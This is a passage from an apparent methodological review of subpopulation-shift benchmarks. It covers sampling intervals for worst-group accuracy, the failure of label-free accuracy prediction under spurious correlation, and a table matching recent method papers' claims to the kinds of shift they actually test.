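If $d$ is 10%, the interval is ±4.6 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set. The version in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* keeps only 116 of them, which widens the interval to ±5.8 points. An interval of ±1 point would require about 3,800 images. A benchmark with 50 images per group can detect a gain of 20 points but can't rank methods that differ by two points.

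Repeating training with new random seeds doesn't replace this interval. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which compares methods on the same extracted features, ERM's worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of exactly zero across seeds, but that accuracy would still change with a new sample of test photographs. Papers should therefore report both the variation between training runs and an interval for the test sample.

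Papers should also account for every run. The same study excludes 33 of its 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a set minimum, but it lists them and repeats the analysis with them included. Excluding failed runs without that second analysis could make a method look more dependable than it is.

More groups make the problem worse. Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models to compare eight methods on datasets with 4 to 16 groups. They single out PDE, which starts from a small balanced set and gradually adds data. The table shows PDE's results.

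| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 2.1 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 1.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 84.3 | 92.2 | 7.9 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 8.6 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 67.6 | 77.7 | 10.1 |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the larger gaps mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit many weak groups at once. Part of the trend is statistical, because the lowest of 16 measurements tends to be further below the mean than the lowest of four. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if all 16 groups had a true accuracy of 78%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 4.6 points below that, almost half the observed gap.

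Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that changing the number of groups or classes also changes other properties of the data, such as how quickly a network learns the shortcut. Their comparison still shows that success on four groups is weak evidence of success on 16. With four classes instead of two, methods with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower average accuracy. But all five datasets test spurious correlation, so even the harder ones don't test attribute imbalance or attribute generalisation.

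### Label the test groups and disclose other uses of labels

Large labelled test groups are expensive, so it would help if developers could predict accuracy without labels. Yu and colleagues compared ten ways of doing this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' actual accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a method ranks the models perfectly, and −1 means it reverses their order.

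| Test data | Mean correlation over ten methods | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++, new contexts | 0.705 | 9 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.059 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.042 | 0 |
| CheXpert, ill women | −0.248 | 1 |

Many of these methods rely on a model's confidence. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women misclassifies blond men with high confidence, so its confidence can't be used to detect these errors.

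The last three test sets also contain only one class each, which distorts the results of some methods regardless of confidence. One such method compares a model's predicted labels on the test set with the true labels in the validation data. Most birds in the Waterbirds validation set are landbirds, but every bird in this test set is a waterbird. The better a model recognises them, the less its predictions resemble the validation labels. The correlation for this method was −0.96, so it ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order.

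Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with PACS, a dataset of objects drawn or photographed in four styles. They predicted accuracy on one class at a time, without a strong spurious correlation, using five methods that don't need a variety of classes. The methods' mean correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, whereas the same methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.28 on CelebA. A strong spurious correlation is therefore a likely cause of the failure, although PACS differs from these datasets in other ways.

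The good result on NICO++ suggests that label-free prediction may help developers choose a model for new contexts. None of the four test sets is a clear case of attribute imbalance, so it is still unclear whether label-free prediction helps under that shift.

Labels also affect which settings and models developers choose. Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by over 70 points, even within carefully chosen ranges. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues trained ERM without attribute labels and got 63.2% on the worst group of CivilComments. Shen and Zhao retrained ERM with models and data from SubpopBench and got 48.2%. They chose models by average validation accuracy, while Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy. This difference probably explains much of the gap. A paper should therefore state which labels were used at each stage and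 what rule was used to choose models.

### Match the claim to the shifts tested

The 12 method papers in the table date from January 2025 to November 2026. They came from searches for work on subpopulation shift and worst-group accuracy, and the sample isn't exhaustive. A claim counts as "general" if the title, the framing or the heading over the results refers to subpopulations or subpopulation shift without naming a particular kind. For example, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) presents results on coloured digits and Waterbirds under the heading "Subpopulation Shift", but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes all six of its datasets as benchmarks for spurious correlation.

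| Paper | Claim | Datasets include | Shifts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Zhao | General | Coloured digits, Waterbirds, CivilComments | Mainly spurious correlation |
| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* | General | Waterbirds, MultiNLI, MetaShift | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, groups missing from feature learning |
| *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* | General | MultiNLI, CivilComments, NICO++, ImageNetBG, Living17 | Attribute imbalance, attribute generalisation |
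| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | Spurious correlation | Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, coloured digits, CivilComments, MultiNLI | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance |
| Jo and colleagues | Spurious correlation | Coloured digits, Waterbirds, CelebA | Spurious correlation, changes within a group |
| *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* | General | Coloured digits, Waterbirds | Spurious correlation |
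| *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* | Spurious correlation | Waterbirds, MetaShift, NICO++ | Spurious correlation, changed contexts |
| Wang and colleagues | General | Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, coloured digits | Mainly spurious correlation |
| *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* | Robustness | Coloured digits, CelebA, CivilComments | Spurious correlation, changes within a group |
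| *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* | General | Five tabular benchmarks, income data | Changed shares of known groups |
| *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* | General | Simulated and real survival data | Changed shares of known groups, outliers |
| Pan and colleagues | General | Four datasets, 343 mixtures each | Spurious correlation, both imbalances |

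At least eight of the 12 papers use Waterbirds or a variant of it, and six use coloured digits. MIMIC-CXR, one of the clearest cases of attribute imbalance in SubpopBench, appears in none of the rows. MultiNLI appears in three, but it has a spurious correlation, so a gain there isn't enough to show that a method helps with a rare attribute.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* has the best support for a general claim, because its datasets include new pairings and new attribute values. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* includes a harder test than usual, which trains the features without the minority groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. ERM then does much worse than random guessing on the worst group. The method refits the last layer with examples of those groups, so the test shows whether the features can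 support an unfamiliar pairing, but not whether a model can recognise one without any examples.

Shen and Zhao describe importance sampling as a way to solve the subpopulation problem, but their assumptions exclude attribute generalisation, and also class imbalance, because class shares must stay the same. Even within those limits, their method is meant to improve average accuracy. With attribute labels, it scored 43.3% on the worst group of CivilComments, 4.8 points below ERM, while its average accuracy was 0.3 points higher.

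An average over many datasets doesn't justify a general claim. In SubpopBench's summary, GroupDRO with attribute labels beat ERM by an average of 7.6 points, but it gained 26.4 points on CelebA and 24.3 on CheXpert and lost 2.8 on ImageNetBG. Reporting a separate result for each type of shift would show these differences, and a paper that tests only one type can name it in the title.

### The case for narrow benchmarks

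A narrow benchmark can isolate one cause, which a broad collection of datasets can't easily do. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues could test models on birds with grey backgrounds because the birds in Waterbirds are pasted onto their backgrounds. A similar test is much harder with chest X-rays, since nobody can remove a patient's age or sex from the image. A small dataset with a known shortcut also takes little compute and makes it easier to find out why a method fails.

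Results on a widely used benchmark can be compared over time only if the protocol stays the same. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 69.1% in SubpopBench and 80.1% for Joshi and colleagues, all with a ResNet-50. These differences are larger than many of the gains reported for new methods. Wang and colleagues take the baseline results in their main comparison from earlier papers, which used their own protocols, so the new method's advantage of about three points could partly reflect differences in tuning. Rerunning ERM and one strong older method under the new protocol would make such comparisons much more reliable.

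Waterbirds may also be nearly saturated as a benchmark. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* reports 92.5% worst-group accuracy on it. If the worst group is still the 642 waterbirds on land, sampling error alone gives an interval of about ±2 points, so small further gains will be hard to distinguish from chance.
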